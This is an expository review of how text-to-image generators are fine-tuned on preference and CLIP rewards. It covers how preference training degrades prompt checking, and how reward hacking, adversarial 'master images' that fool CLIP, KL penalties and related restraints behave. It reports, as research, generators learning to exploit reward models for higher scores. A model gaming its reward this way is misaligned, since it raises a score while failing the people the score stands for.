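Kirstain and colleagues looked at cases where PickScore and CLIP disagreed and noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive picture, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well. Accuracy in predicting human choices doesn't measure how serious this problem is, because a prediction counts as correct even if the person chose on looks alone.

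Su and colleagues separated the two by reversing the usual comparison. They kept the image fixed and tested whether each model scored a correct description higher than an incorrect one, so image quality could not influence the result. The tests came from existing datasets. Winoground reverses who does what to whom. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps objects and attributes, WhatsUp tests positions, and CVBench tests relations and counting. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50 in every column. The first column shows accuracy on human choices from ImageReward's test set.

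| Model | Human choices | Average of visual tests | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp | CVBench, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
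| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The Winoground figures are much higher than the 4% to 8% that Lin and colleagues reported, but only because each choice of caption counts separately here.

The largest losses are in the last two rows. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model with no training on preferences, and its score, like VQAScore, is its probability of answering "Yes". HPSv3 predicts human choices about 10 points better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its accuracy is lower on Winoground (66.9% against 83.4%) and on SugarCrepe's swaps (72.1% against 95.7%). When SugarCrepe adds a false detail to the description, HPSv3 detects it 79.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the original CLIP, a far smaller network.

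Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues, who made it, name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. How much HPSv3 lost is therefore uncertain, because some of the gap reflects the difference between the two releases if Ma and colleagues are right. Su and colleagues' own training runs, where the starting model is certain, do show a loss. When they trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, on ImageReward's pairs, its accuracy on human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. On WhatsUp it fell by 18 points. The same training lowered the average of an unrelated model, SmolVLM2, from 76.1% to 69.4%.

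The relevant comparison for PickScore and HPSv2 is with CLIP, but it depends on the version, which Su and colleagues do not name. It was probably ViT-H/14, the network from which both preference models started, because its 57.1% on human choices is exactly what Wu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report for that network. But the figures for all five older models in that column match Ma and colleagues' table, so Su and colleagues may have copied the column and run a different CLIP on the visual tests.

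If the CLIP model in the table was ViT-H/14, preference training lowered the average score by 4.4 points for PickScore and 1.9 for HPSv2, with no change in architecture. PickScore's largest losses were on false additions (8 points), swaps (7 points) and a second counting test, CountBench (9 points). Neither model lost much on Winoground or WhatsUp because CLIP was already close to chance on both. ImageReward's average is about the same as CLIP's, but it started from BLIP, which the table leaves out, so its loss can't be measured from the table.

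### A loss that may not matter, and one that does

Tests that compare two prompts for one image could overstate the damage. A model trained only on pairs that share a prompt can add an arbitrary amount to all of a prompt's scores, which can distort comparisons between prompts. For example, a model that gives higher scores to longer prompts would do badly when SugarCrepe adds a false detail, but this bias would be harmless in fine-tuning methods that compare images for the same prompt.

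Another experiment by Su and colleagues is closer to how developers use a reward. For each GenEval prompt, a generator made 50 images, each scoring model picked one, and GenEval graded the picks. With the fast generator SD-Turbo, CLIP's picks passed 57.3% of the time, HPSv2's 57.9%, PickScore's 60.0% and HPSv3's 62.4%. With FLUX.1-Schnell, a more capable generator, CLIP's picks passed 75.7% of the time, HPSv2's 71.8%, PickScore's 71.6% and HPSv3's 75.5%. GenEval itself relies on CLIP, which may help CLIP's picks a little, but PickScore still went from almost three points ahead of CLIP to four points behind.

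A plausible reason is that weak generators tend to fail in several ways at once. If a picture of two dogs contains one dog and a furry blur, a model that penalizes blurs will give it a low score and appear to have counted the dogs. A stronger generator is more likely to draw three clear dogs, and penalizing blurs won't catch that error. This would also explain why PickScore did so well on TIA2, where every image came from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Two generators are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the preference models' apparent skill at checking images against prompts depends partly on the faults in those images.

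### Why looks can crowd out content

Su and colleagues attribute the loss to the structure of the training pairs. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, sharpness and artifacts as well as in content. They divide the score into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the average score that image x would receive over all prompts, so it represents general appeal, and m(x, c) is whatever depends on the match with this prompt. The lead in the Bradley-Terry formula is then

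[a(x_w) − a(x_l)] + [m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c)].

The loss depends only on the sum of a(x) and m(x, c), so if looks alone can predict the choice, a model can lower its loss through a(x) and never learn to check the content. The slope 1 − P makes this worse. Suppose the chosen image leads by 3 on looks alone. P is then 0.95 and the slope is 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 it would be if the images looked equally good. If the rejected image also contains a counting error, the example teaches the model almost nothing about counting. When people choose the prettier image despite an error, as the instructions for HPSv2 sometimes required, training pushes m(x, c) in the wrong direction.

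The shortcut exists in some datasets. On Wu and colleagues' test set, the Aesthetic Score Predictor, which uses only the image, agreed with 76.8% of the choices, while ImageReward, which also uses the prompt, agreed with 74.0%. The images in each pair came from different generators, or one was a photograph, so they often differed obviously in finish. On PickScore's test set, as in Ba and colleagues' experiment, the predictor did no better than guessing.

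That contrast does not fit the explanation perfectly. If only the ease of the shortcut mattered, HPSv2 should have lost more than PickScore, but it lost less in Su and colleagues' table. The Aesthetic Score Predictor learned from other people's ratings, though, and a predictor trained on the web app's choices might find an equally good shortcut in them. HPSv2's training also left the early layers of both encoders unchanged, which may have protected some of CLIP's abilities. A change to the data supports the explanation better. When Su and colleagues mixed in pairs that share an image and differ only in the prompt (CrossPairs), Qwen3-2B kept almost all of its visual accuracy and predicted human choices just as well.

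### Gentler training did not prevent it

If the training is overwriting useful weights, changing them less might help. Su and colleagues tried this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA to add to it. Because B and A are narrow matrices, the correction can alter W in only a few independent directions, eight or two in these runs. They also tried training only the last four layers of the language model instead of the last nine. Each method predicted human choices slightly less well and preserved slightly more visual accuracy, but none came close to the original model's accuracy.

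They next merged the weights of the original model with those of the trained one:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · original + λ · trained

Setting λ = 1, which means no merging, predicted human choices best, although such mixtures often combine the strengths of both models in other settings. At intermediate values, visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two endpoints. Small values of λ, which stay closest to the original, did especially badly.

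Kirstain and colleagues had tried a different safeguard for PickScore. Hoping to preserve the model's general abilities, they kept part of CLIP's original task and trained it to also distinguish the chosen image from images for other prompts in the batch. Accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 70.5% to 65.2%, and they abandoned the idea without reporting whether it had preserved those abilities.

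Two details suggest that some of the ability Su and colleagues interpret as forgotten may remain in the network, unused. First, they measured the original model by its probability of answering "Yes" and the trained model by a new output layer that started from random weights, so the two measurements differ in how the answer is read out as well as in training. Second, checkpoints from early in training had worse visual accuracy than later ones, which is odd if training gradually erases what the model knew. A new output layer that had not yet learned to use the relevant features would produce that pattern.

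Su and colleagues also trained a version with no new output layer, applying the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the probability of "Yes". It kept most of its visual accuracy throughout, but predicted human choices about two points less well. The formula may partly explain the weaker predictions. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so this version could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence, even when nearly everyone would agree. Multiplying the difference by a larger constant would remove that limit, but Su and colleagues do not report trying it.

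## How a reward changes the generator, and what restrains it

Developers can use the same score, from CLIP or from a preference model, in ways that change the generator by very different amounts. The mildest method picks the highest-scoring of several finished images and leaves the generator unchanged. Reward-weighted training trains the generator on its own higher-scoring images. Policy-gradient methods produce new images throughout training and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward-gradient methods calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, and adjust the generator's weights accordingly.

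### Selecting and reweighting images

In best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidate images for a prompt, the reward model only has to rank images generated from the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that a preference model's scores aren't comparable across prompts.

The pressure from selection grows slowly with n. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the original generator's images is an exploit, meaning that it has a flaw that happens to raise its score. Exploits score 0.40, and all other images score 0.30, a fairly typical value for HPSv2. With n = 16, the probability that selection picks an exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. With n = 256, it is 23%. Selection can only pick images that the generator makes, and each picture a user requests takes n times as much computation to produce.

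Reward-weighted training makes the change permanent. As Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, the developer generates a large set of images with the original model, weights them by their scores or discards the low-scoring ones, and then continues ordinary training on this set. The reward model has to supply a number for each image. Because scores for different prompts lack a common scale, weights that compare images across prompts would make the generator train mostly on the prompts with the highest scores.

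A fixed set of images also limits what the generator can learn. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this limit in two runs of its own training method, described below. One run used 51,200 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made in advance. The other used the same number of images, but the current generator made them during training. The run with fresh images reached the other's final reward after about 10 of its 100 epochs and kept improving. Fresh images also increase the pressure to exploit the reward, since an exploit that becomes slightly more common in one round appears more often in the next round's images.

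### Policy-gradient methods

DDPO, which Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each denoising step as a decision. The network predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds random noise of size σ. The step therefore follows a normal distribution, and the log-probability of a whole path from pure noise to a finished image is

log p(path | c) = −½ Σ_t ‖x(t−1) − μ(x(t), c)‖² / σ_t² + constant.

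Here t counts down to 0, where the image is finished. Each update follows the gradient of A · log p(path | c) with respect to the network's weights. The advantage A is the reward minus its expected value, usually divided by its standard deviation. The update moves each predicted mean towards the step the sampler took if the image scores better than expected, and away from it if the image scores worse, by an amount that depends on the size of A.

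The reward affects the update only through A, so any program that returns a number can serve as the reward. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the HPS reward with a binary one, giving 1 to images that scored above 0.28 and 0 to the rest, and the generator learned to exceed the threshold more often. A binary reward also reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model. In the example above, both kinds of image would receive a 1, so training would not favour the exploit.

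A single reward gives only crude guidance on a whole image and the 50 denoising steps that produced it, so the updates are noisy. DDPO reduces the noise by tracking the mean and spread of the rewards for each prompt. This works when there are few prompts. Deng and colleagues trained on 45 prompts for paintings of animals, and DDPO raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.340. When they used more than 100,000 prompts, the score fell from 0.269 to 0.246 and some images turned into meaningless noise. This was a training failure and not reward hacking, because the reward fell along with image quality.

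The group-relative methods of 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, borrow a remedy from the training of language models. For each prompt, the current generator makes a group of images, 12 in DanceGRPO, and the advantage of image i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the reward model adds the same amount to every score for a prompt, that amount cancels out. A flow model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, which leaves no step probabilities to adjust. The methods therefore add noise at every step and correct the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of finished images stays the same.

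Both methods also clip their updates. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the recent copy of the generator that made the images. The quantity to maximise is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

For a good image, raising ρ above 1 + ε brings no further gain. Clipping keeps any one update from being too large, but it doesn't limit the total change, because the recent copy is replaced as training continues. Groups and clipping let Xue and colleagues train on more than 10,000 prompts.

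### Reward-gradient methods

If the reward model is differentiable, a developer can do better than trial and error. The chain rule splits the slope of the reward with respect to the generator's weights θ into two factors:

∇_θ r = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_x r.

The second factor gives the direction in which every pixel should change to raise the score, and the first translates that direction into changes to the weights. CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 all provide this gradient, ∇_x r. A program that returns a whole-number count of dogs does not, because a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the count unchanged. Clark and colleagues still used an object detector as a reward by taking its confidence scores and box areas, which vary smoothly.

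DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, runs the sampler to the end, scores the finished image and backpropagates the gradient through the denoising steps. Backpropagating through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory, and the gradients grow so large that training suffers. Clark and colleagues got better results by going back only a few steps, and going back just one made the most efficient use of computing time. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so updating them from the last step alone also changes the earlier steps. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops at a random step near the end, predicts the finished image in one jump and scores the prediction.

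The extra information makes training much faster. On an aesthetic score, DRaFT reached a given reward more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Xue and colleagues compared the scores that different methods reach when training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS alone or on CLIP alone. They included DPO, which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse images instead of on scores.

| Method | HPS after training on HPS | CLIP score after training on CLIP |
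|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. ReFL achieved about 94% of DanceGRPO's gain on HPS and 95% of its gain on CLIP, so a good policy-gradient method can raise a reward as high as a reward-gradient method can, though it may need many more images. The results also mean that a developer can raise a similarity score about as reliably as a preference score. However, the table shows only the rewards, and a method with a higher reward did not necessarily make better pictures.

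### The KL penalty and its solution

The standard restraint is the KL penalty. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref), where KL(p ‖ p_ref) = E[log p(x | c) − log p_ref(x | c)].

Both averages are over images from the fine-tuned generator p, p_ref is the original generator, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible p has a simple form, which Deng and colleagues use as the basis of their method:

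p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c).

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* turns the objective into β log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so p* maximizes the objective. This optimum multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Reward-weighted training with weights of exp(r/β) has the same target distribution.

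Exponential growth can make the result very sensitive to β. In the earlier example, the exploit has an original probability of 0.001 and a reward 0.10 higher than other images. At β = 0.02 its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and it makes up about 13% of the output. Halving β to 0.01 raises the factor to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the exploit's share to about 96%. The share jumps because the KL penalty for making only exploits falls below the reward gain of 0.10. A generator that makes only exploits has a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9, from the original, so its penalty is 0.138 at β = 0.02 and 0.069 at β = 0.01.

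The penalty restrains rarer exploits more strongly. If the exploit's original probability were one in a million, its share at β = 0.01 would be about 2%. In this sense, the penalty keeps images near the region where the reward model is accurate. But the formula uses only an image's original probability and its score, so the penalty would restrain the images that scored 0.40 just as much if they were excellent.

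Developers cannot directly compute the KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished images, because many different denoising paths can lead to the same image. For the penalty, they instead use the divergence between the models' whole paths, which is at least as large. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) calculates this as the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions, summed over the denoising steps.

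PRDP, Deng and colleagues' method, trains the generator to satisfy the formula for p* directly. Taking logarithms gives log(p*/p_ref) = r/β − log Z(c), and Z(c) cancels when one subtracts the equation for one image from that for another image with the same prompt. The loss for two paths a and b is

[ log(p(a)/p_ref(a)) − log(p(b)/p_ref(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))/β ]².

For an exploit and an ordinary image at β = 0.02, the difference between the two logarithms should be 5. Once it is, the loss is zero and no longer changes the model, whereas an unpenalised policy gradient would keep changing it. Training with this loss was unstable until Deng and colleagues added a form of clipping. It then succeeded on the 100,000 prompts on which DDPO had failed, raising the average HPSv2 score from 0.269 to 0.318.

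### How group normalisation magnifies small differences

Group-relative methods divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so they discard the size of the differences. Three images that score 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 have a standard deviation of about 0.0008, and their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 give the same advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*. Preference models often give very similar scores to images from the same prompt, and the remaining differences may be mostly noise or a slight bias towards some style. After normalisation, training responds to them as strongly as to an obvious difference in quality.

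Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO includes this penalty but weighs it against the normalised advantages. If the standard deviation s is roughly constant, dividing the reward by s but not the penalty has the same effect as multiplying β by s. With s = 0.01, a setting of β = 1 therefore corresponds to β = 0.01 in the example above, where the exploit took over. The effective penalty shrinks further as the scores in a group move closer together.

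Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model picks the better image in every pair within a group, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread the images out between 0 and 1, so small errors no longer dominate.

That explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO normalises the win rates as well. If the three images above win none, half and all of their comparisons, their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their advantages are again about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Win rates do remove the extra advantage from winning by a large margin. In a group of eight where one image scores far above seven equal ones, normalised scores give it an advantage of 2.6. If it wins all its comparisons and the others are ranked in order below it, win rates give it 1.5. An image that exploits the reward model to get an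 unusually high score therefore gains less from its lead. The comparisons may also be more accurate than the differences between separately assigned scores.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps to separate these effects. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on scores from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores one image at a time, and then repeated the training with win rates calculated from those scores. On their own benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks images from 600 prompts point by point, the original generator got 61.3, training on scores 63.6, training on their win rates 64.3, and Pref-GRPO with its pairwise judge 69.5. The order was the same on GenEval, with results of 62.9, 67.3, 68.1 and 70.5. Most of Pref-GRPO's measured gain over training on scores therefore came from the better judge. However, training directly on the scores made the images unnaturally dark, and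 switching to win rates alone reduced this considerably.

Pairwise judging takes longer, but not prohibitively so. The time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images in a group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen. The method also tolerated random errors in the judge's decisions. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of them, the benchmark score fell only to 67.9. Random errors are easier to tolerate, however, because they tend to cancel out over many images. A judge with a consistent bias towards a certain style would still push the generator towards it.

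### Reward gradients as an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes the pixels very slightly to alter the classifier's answer, so that it might label a picture of a bear as a cat even though the picture still looks like a bear. The attacker finds which way to change the pixels by differentiating the classifier's output with respect to them. A reward-gradient method likewise differentiates the reward model's output with respect to the pixels.

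Small changes to an image can add up to a large change in its score because an image contains so many numbers. A CLIP model that takes 224-by-224-pixel images has about 150,000 inputs. If changing any one of them by a barely visible amount can raise the score by a millionth, changing all of them in the right directions can raise it by about 0.15, which is half of a typical HPSv2 score, without improving the picture.

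Policy-gradient methods are less directly exposed to exploits because they can only reward one that the generator has already produced. In 300 iterations, DanceGRPO scores about 115,000 images, so an exploit with a constant probability of one in a million per image would have roughly one chance in nine of appearing at all. A reward gradient can push the generator towards an image it has never made. But the gradient has to act through weights that the generator uses for every prompt, so fine-tuning is more likely to produce a recurring texture or style than noise tailored to one picture. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning a generator so that a classifier would label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

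Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose that a reward model is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning that it falls steeply after a small change to the image. They define sharpness as the average of

r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ of length less than ρ.

To test the idea, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the sharpness during training, using PickScore and ImageReward as proxies for human judgment. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weaker support than it looks, because all the measurements come from a single training run, and anything that rises steadily while the pictures get worse will show a strong negative correlation.

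Their remedy, RSA-FT, smooths the reward without retraining the reward model. At each training step it moves the image a short distance in the direction that lowers its score most quickly:

x′ = x − ρ · ∇_x r / ‖∇_x r‖.

The training then uses the gradient at x′ instead of at x. A high score contributes little if it vanishes after a tiny change to the image. RSA-FT makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights before calculating the update.

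On Stable Diffusion 1.5, RSA-FT improved the results of all four reward-gradient methods that Kim and Sim tried. With ReFL, the HPS score (multiplied by 100 here) on a common set of prompts rose from 34.95 to 35.81, and PickScore, which was not used in training, rose from 21.96 to 22.13. AlignProp, a relative of DRaFT that backpropagates through a random number of steps, improved much more, from about 25 to 32 on HPS. The original generator had scored 23.6, so ordinary AlignProp had barely raised the reward it was trained on. Smoothing therefore seems to have helped AlignProp mainly by making the training work, rather than by preventing reward hacking. In a small study with 17 annotators, people preferred the RSA-FT images. The single-reward runs all used HPSv2, so it is unknown whether CLIP's similarity score has the same sharp regions or whether smoothing would help as much with it.

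### What the inevitability proof assumes

Clark and colleagues regard reward hacking as a sign that the reward is deficient. Jena and colleagues disagree and offer a proof that hacking is inevitable whatever the reward. They consider choosing a distribution p(x | c) of images x for each prompt c solely to maximise the average reward. The average cannot exceed the highest reward, and equals it only if every generated image attains it. The best distribution therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image for each prompt or, if several tie, on those images in any proportions.

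The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that training includes no penalty and runs to the exact optimum, and that the reward is not flat at its peak. With a KL penalty, the conclusion no longer follows, because p* gives some probability to every image that the original generator could make. A pass mark can violate the last assumption, because a great many images may share the top score. Real generators have finite networks and finite training, but they do move in the direction the proof describes. Clark and colleagues found that their models ended up making very similar high-scoring images, and Xue and colleagues found that different starting noise tended to give similar images after training.

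Jena and colleagues also use "reward hacking" to mean this loss of variety, not a loss of quality. The proof shows that maximising the reward alone collapses the output to one picture per prompt, even if the reward perfectly measures how much people like each picture. With such a reward, that picture would be the best one possible. Whether quality also suffers depends on which picture gets the highest reward, so Clark and colleagues are right to blame the reward for a loss of quality.

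Clark and colleagues tried switching off a random part of the reward model each time they used it, hoping that no exploit would work on every version. Jena and colleagues point out that the average over all these versions is just another reward function with its own highest-scoring image, so by the same argument this does not solve the problem.

### How well the restraints work

Deng and colleagues report the clearest apparent success for a KL penalty. They trained on an aesthetic score computed from the image alone, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. DDPO without a penalty came to make much the same picture for every animal. PRDP, which includes the penalty, made more attractive pictures that still showed the right animals. But the two methods also use different losses, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the penalty. The reward was also unusually easy to exploit because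 it didn't depend on the prompt.

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, report that leaving out the KL term made very little difference to DanceGRPO's performance, and they omit it by default, though they give no figures. Their generator still developed an unnatural, oily look when they trained it on HPS alone, which they countered by adding CLIP as a second reward. Their report therefore doesn't show that DanceGRPO is immune to reward hacking.

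Short training may explain why the penalty seemed unnecessary. In an idealised method, each update multiplies the probability of every image by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and rescales the total to 1. After k updates with no penalty, the distribution is p_ref(x) · exp(kηr(x)), up to rescaling. This is the solution of the penalised problem with β = 1/(kη). In this idealised case, stopping early is equivalent to imposing a KL penalty, so a developer who always stops early would notice little difference after removing the explicit one. Real updates change a network's weights and only roughly follow this pattern.

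The same calculation shows why early stopping is hard to get right. With η = 1, the exploit's share rises from 0.1% to 13% in the first 50 updates and to 96% in the next 50. The reward increases throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. The images began to collapse at around step 160 while the reward kept rising. To know when to stop, a developer needs a held-out score or a person looking at the images.

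Clark and colleagues tried both a KL penalty and early stopping with DRaFT, but found that a simpler method worked best. They train a LoRA correction to the generator's weights, then multiply it by a number below 1 when generating images. A user can adjust this number after training, whereas each new value of β, the weight of the KL penalty, requires another training run. The right β also depends on the generator. With the same rewards and training method, Jena and colleagues got their best pictures from SDXL at a β of 10 and from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at 10. Each setting they tried took 32 hours of processor time on high-end H100 chips. LoRA scaling generally gave a better balance of reward and variety than the KL penalty for generators trained on PickScore, but a worse one for those trained on HPSv2.

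Adaptive restraints try to avoid applying the same force everywhere. Jena and colleagues note that the early denoising steps settle the overall composition and the later ones fill in the detail. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, therefore starts with the original generator's predictions and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned generator's:

prediction at step t = γ(t) · original + (1 − γ(t)) · fine-tuned,

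where γ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise disappears. It requires no further training. In a study with 36 participants, people found the resulting images more varied and better looking than those of the unrestrained DRaFT model, though this doesn't show that people would prefer them to images from a well-tuned KL penalty. The method suits rewards that mainly change style. If the original generator has already placed three dogs where the prompt asks for four, the later steps may be unable to add another, and Jena and colleagues found no significant improvement in prompt adherence.

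GARDO, the method that He and colleagues tested on legible text, instead varies the penalty from image to image. It penalises only the images whose rewards are most uncertain. It also periodically replaces the penalty's reference, initially the original generator, with a more recent version so that the penalty doesn't hold back real progress. Replacing the reference makes the selective penalty essential. If a developer applied a uniform penalty at β = 0.02, reached the optimum, made the result the new reference and repeated the process, the exploit's odds would rise by another factor of 148. Its share would rise from 13% to 96%, the same as if β had been 0.01 from the start.

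## What happens when similarity is maximised

The simplest way to see what a similarity score rewards is to search for the highest-scoring image directly, without a generator. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a noisy grey image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the cosine similarity between the image's vector and a prompt's vector. With ordinary CLIP, the search mainly produced noise.

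That does not mean that CLIP has learned nothing about how things look. Croce and colleagues repeated the search with adversarially trained versions of CLIP. One training method adjusts the image encoder φ to lower

max ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all changes δ of at most 4/255 per pixel.

For each photograph, the training looks for the barely visible change that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean photograph, then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Maximising the similarity score with the retrained encoder produced recognisable pictures, including famous paintings and public figures. The training used ordinary ImageNet photographs without captions, so it is very unlikely to have taught the encoder what those paintings look like. More likely, the original encoder already contained this information, and the training removed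 easier ways of raising the score.

Restricting the search has a similar effect. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary CLIP but scored many shifted, recoloured and noisy copies of the image at once. It also penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels and started at 64 by 64 pixels before moving to higher resolutions. The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" then produced a picture of that scene. A panda still scores well after the image is altered in these ways, unlike a pattern that depends on exact pixel values.

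Maximising similarity can produce a recognisable image whose closest words in CLIP are unrelated to the prompt. For "A beautiful landscape", Kazemi and colleagues compared CLIP's vectors for about 12,000 words with the vectors of the prompt and of the optimised image. The words nearest the prompt were ones such as "scenic" and "nature", but those nearest the image were mostly insults and obscenities. A safety filter flagged the image as sexual or otherwise unsuitable on all three attempts.

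### One image for many captions

One image might score well with several unrelated captions if a high cosine doesn't require a faithful picture. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for such images by maximising the lowest of an image's cosines with a list of captions. Their first captions were the titles and artists of ten famous works. The real *Mona Lisa* had a cosine of 0.32 with its own caption and between 0.07 and 0.19 with the other nine. An unrecognisable image, found by changing pixels freely, had a cosine of about 0.54 with each of the ten.

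They also targeted 25 ImageNet categories with one image, which scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs in those categories and 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted categories.

The low scores of genuine matches help to explain this. Suppose that ten caption vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to one another. The vector that points along their sum has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with every one of them, which is about what a genuine photograph gets with its own caption. If each pair of captions has a cosine c, the figure becomes

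√[(1 + 9c) / 10],

and a c of only 0.21 is enough for 0.54. A vector can therefore beat the true matches by pointing towards what the captions have in common.

Photographs don't seem to produce such vectors. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions (the modality gap), and Freiberger and colleagues argue that the master images lie outside the region that natural images occupy. In one test they started from an existing picture and allowed each pixel to change by up to 15 of its 255 brightness levels. The altered picture still resembled the original, with some visible patterns, but the cosine between the two images' vectors was only 0.29.

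CLIP was trained on batches of web images, which did not include master images (images that match many captions at once), so training never corrected the vectors CLIP gives them. A master image in a batch would have been penalised, because an image that matches ten captions equally well gives its true caption a probability of at most 10%, and the loss pushes that probability towards 100%. A fine-tuned generator that learned to produce master images could earn a high reward while ignoring its prompts.

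Closing part of the modality gap helped less than it first appeared to. After Freiberger and colleagues moved the image and text vectors closer together, the 25-category image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs. But when they searched for a new image against the altered model, they found one that outscored 63.2%. BLIP was also vulnerable, as was SigLIP, a later network trained on a similar matching task.

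Finding an exploit does not require gradients either. Freiberger and colleagues also searched by trial and error among images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce, using only the scores. After 18,000 rounds, they had an image that matched each of the ten artworks' titles better than the artwork itself did, with cosines from 0.32 to 0.38. A policy-gradient method could therefore find such images in principle, although it would have to reach them through the generator's denoising steps.

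### CLIP guidance and the GLIDE experiment

Before fine-tuning on rewards became common, developers used CLIP to steer a generator while it made each picture. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared this with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes to the generator's own prediction. For CLIP guidance, they changed the predicted mean μ of each denoising step to

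μ + s · Σ · ∇_x [f(x) · g(c)].

Here f(x) and g(c) are CLIP's vectors for the partly noised image and the prompt, Σ is the variance of the step, and s sets the strength. Ordinary CLIP had not learned to handle partly noised images, so a version was trained on them.

In theory the two methods have nearly the same aim. Classifier-free guidance follows the slope of log [p(x | c) / p(x)], which measures how much more likely the image is with the prompt than without it. A perfectly trained CLIP would estimate the same quantity, up to a constant. But a denoising network learns to predict the noise in an image, which amounts to learning a slope at every pixel, while CLIP learns only to score whole images. Two networks that give every training image the same score can still have very different slopes. This would explain why CLIP is better at scoring finished images than at guiding changes to them.

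As Nichol and colleagues strengthened the guidance, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did at a similar level of image quality. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples instead of matching the prompt better, so they asked people to compare the images. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins.

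| Method | Match with caption | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

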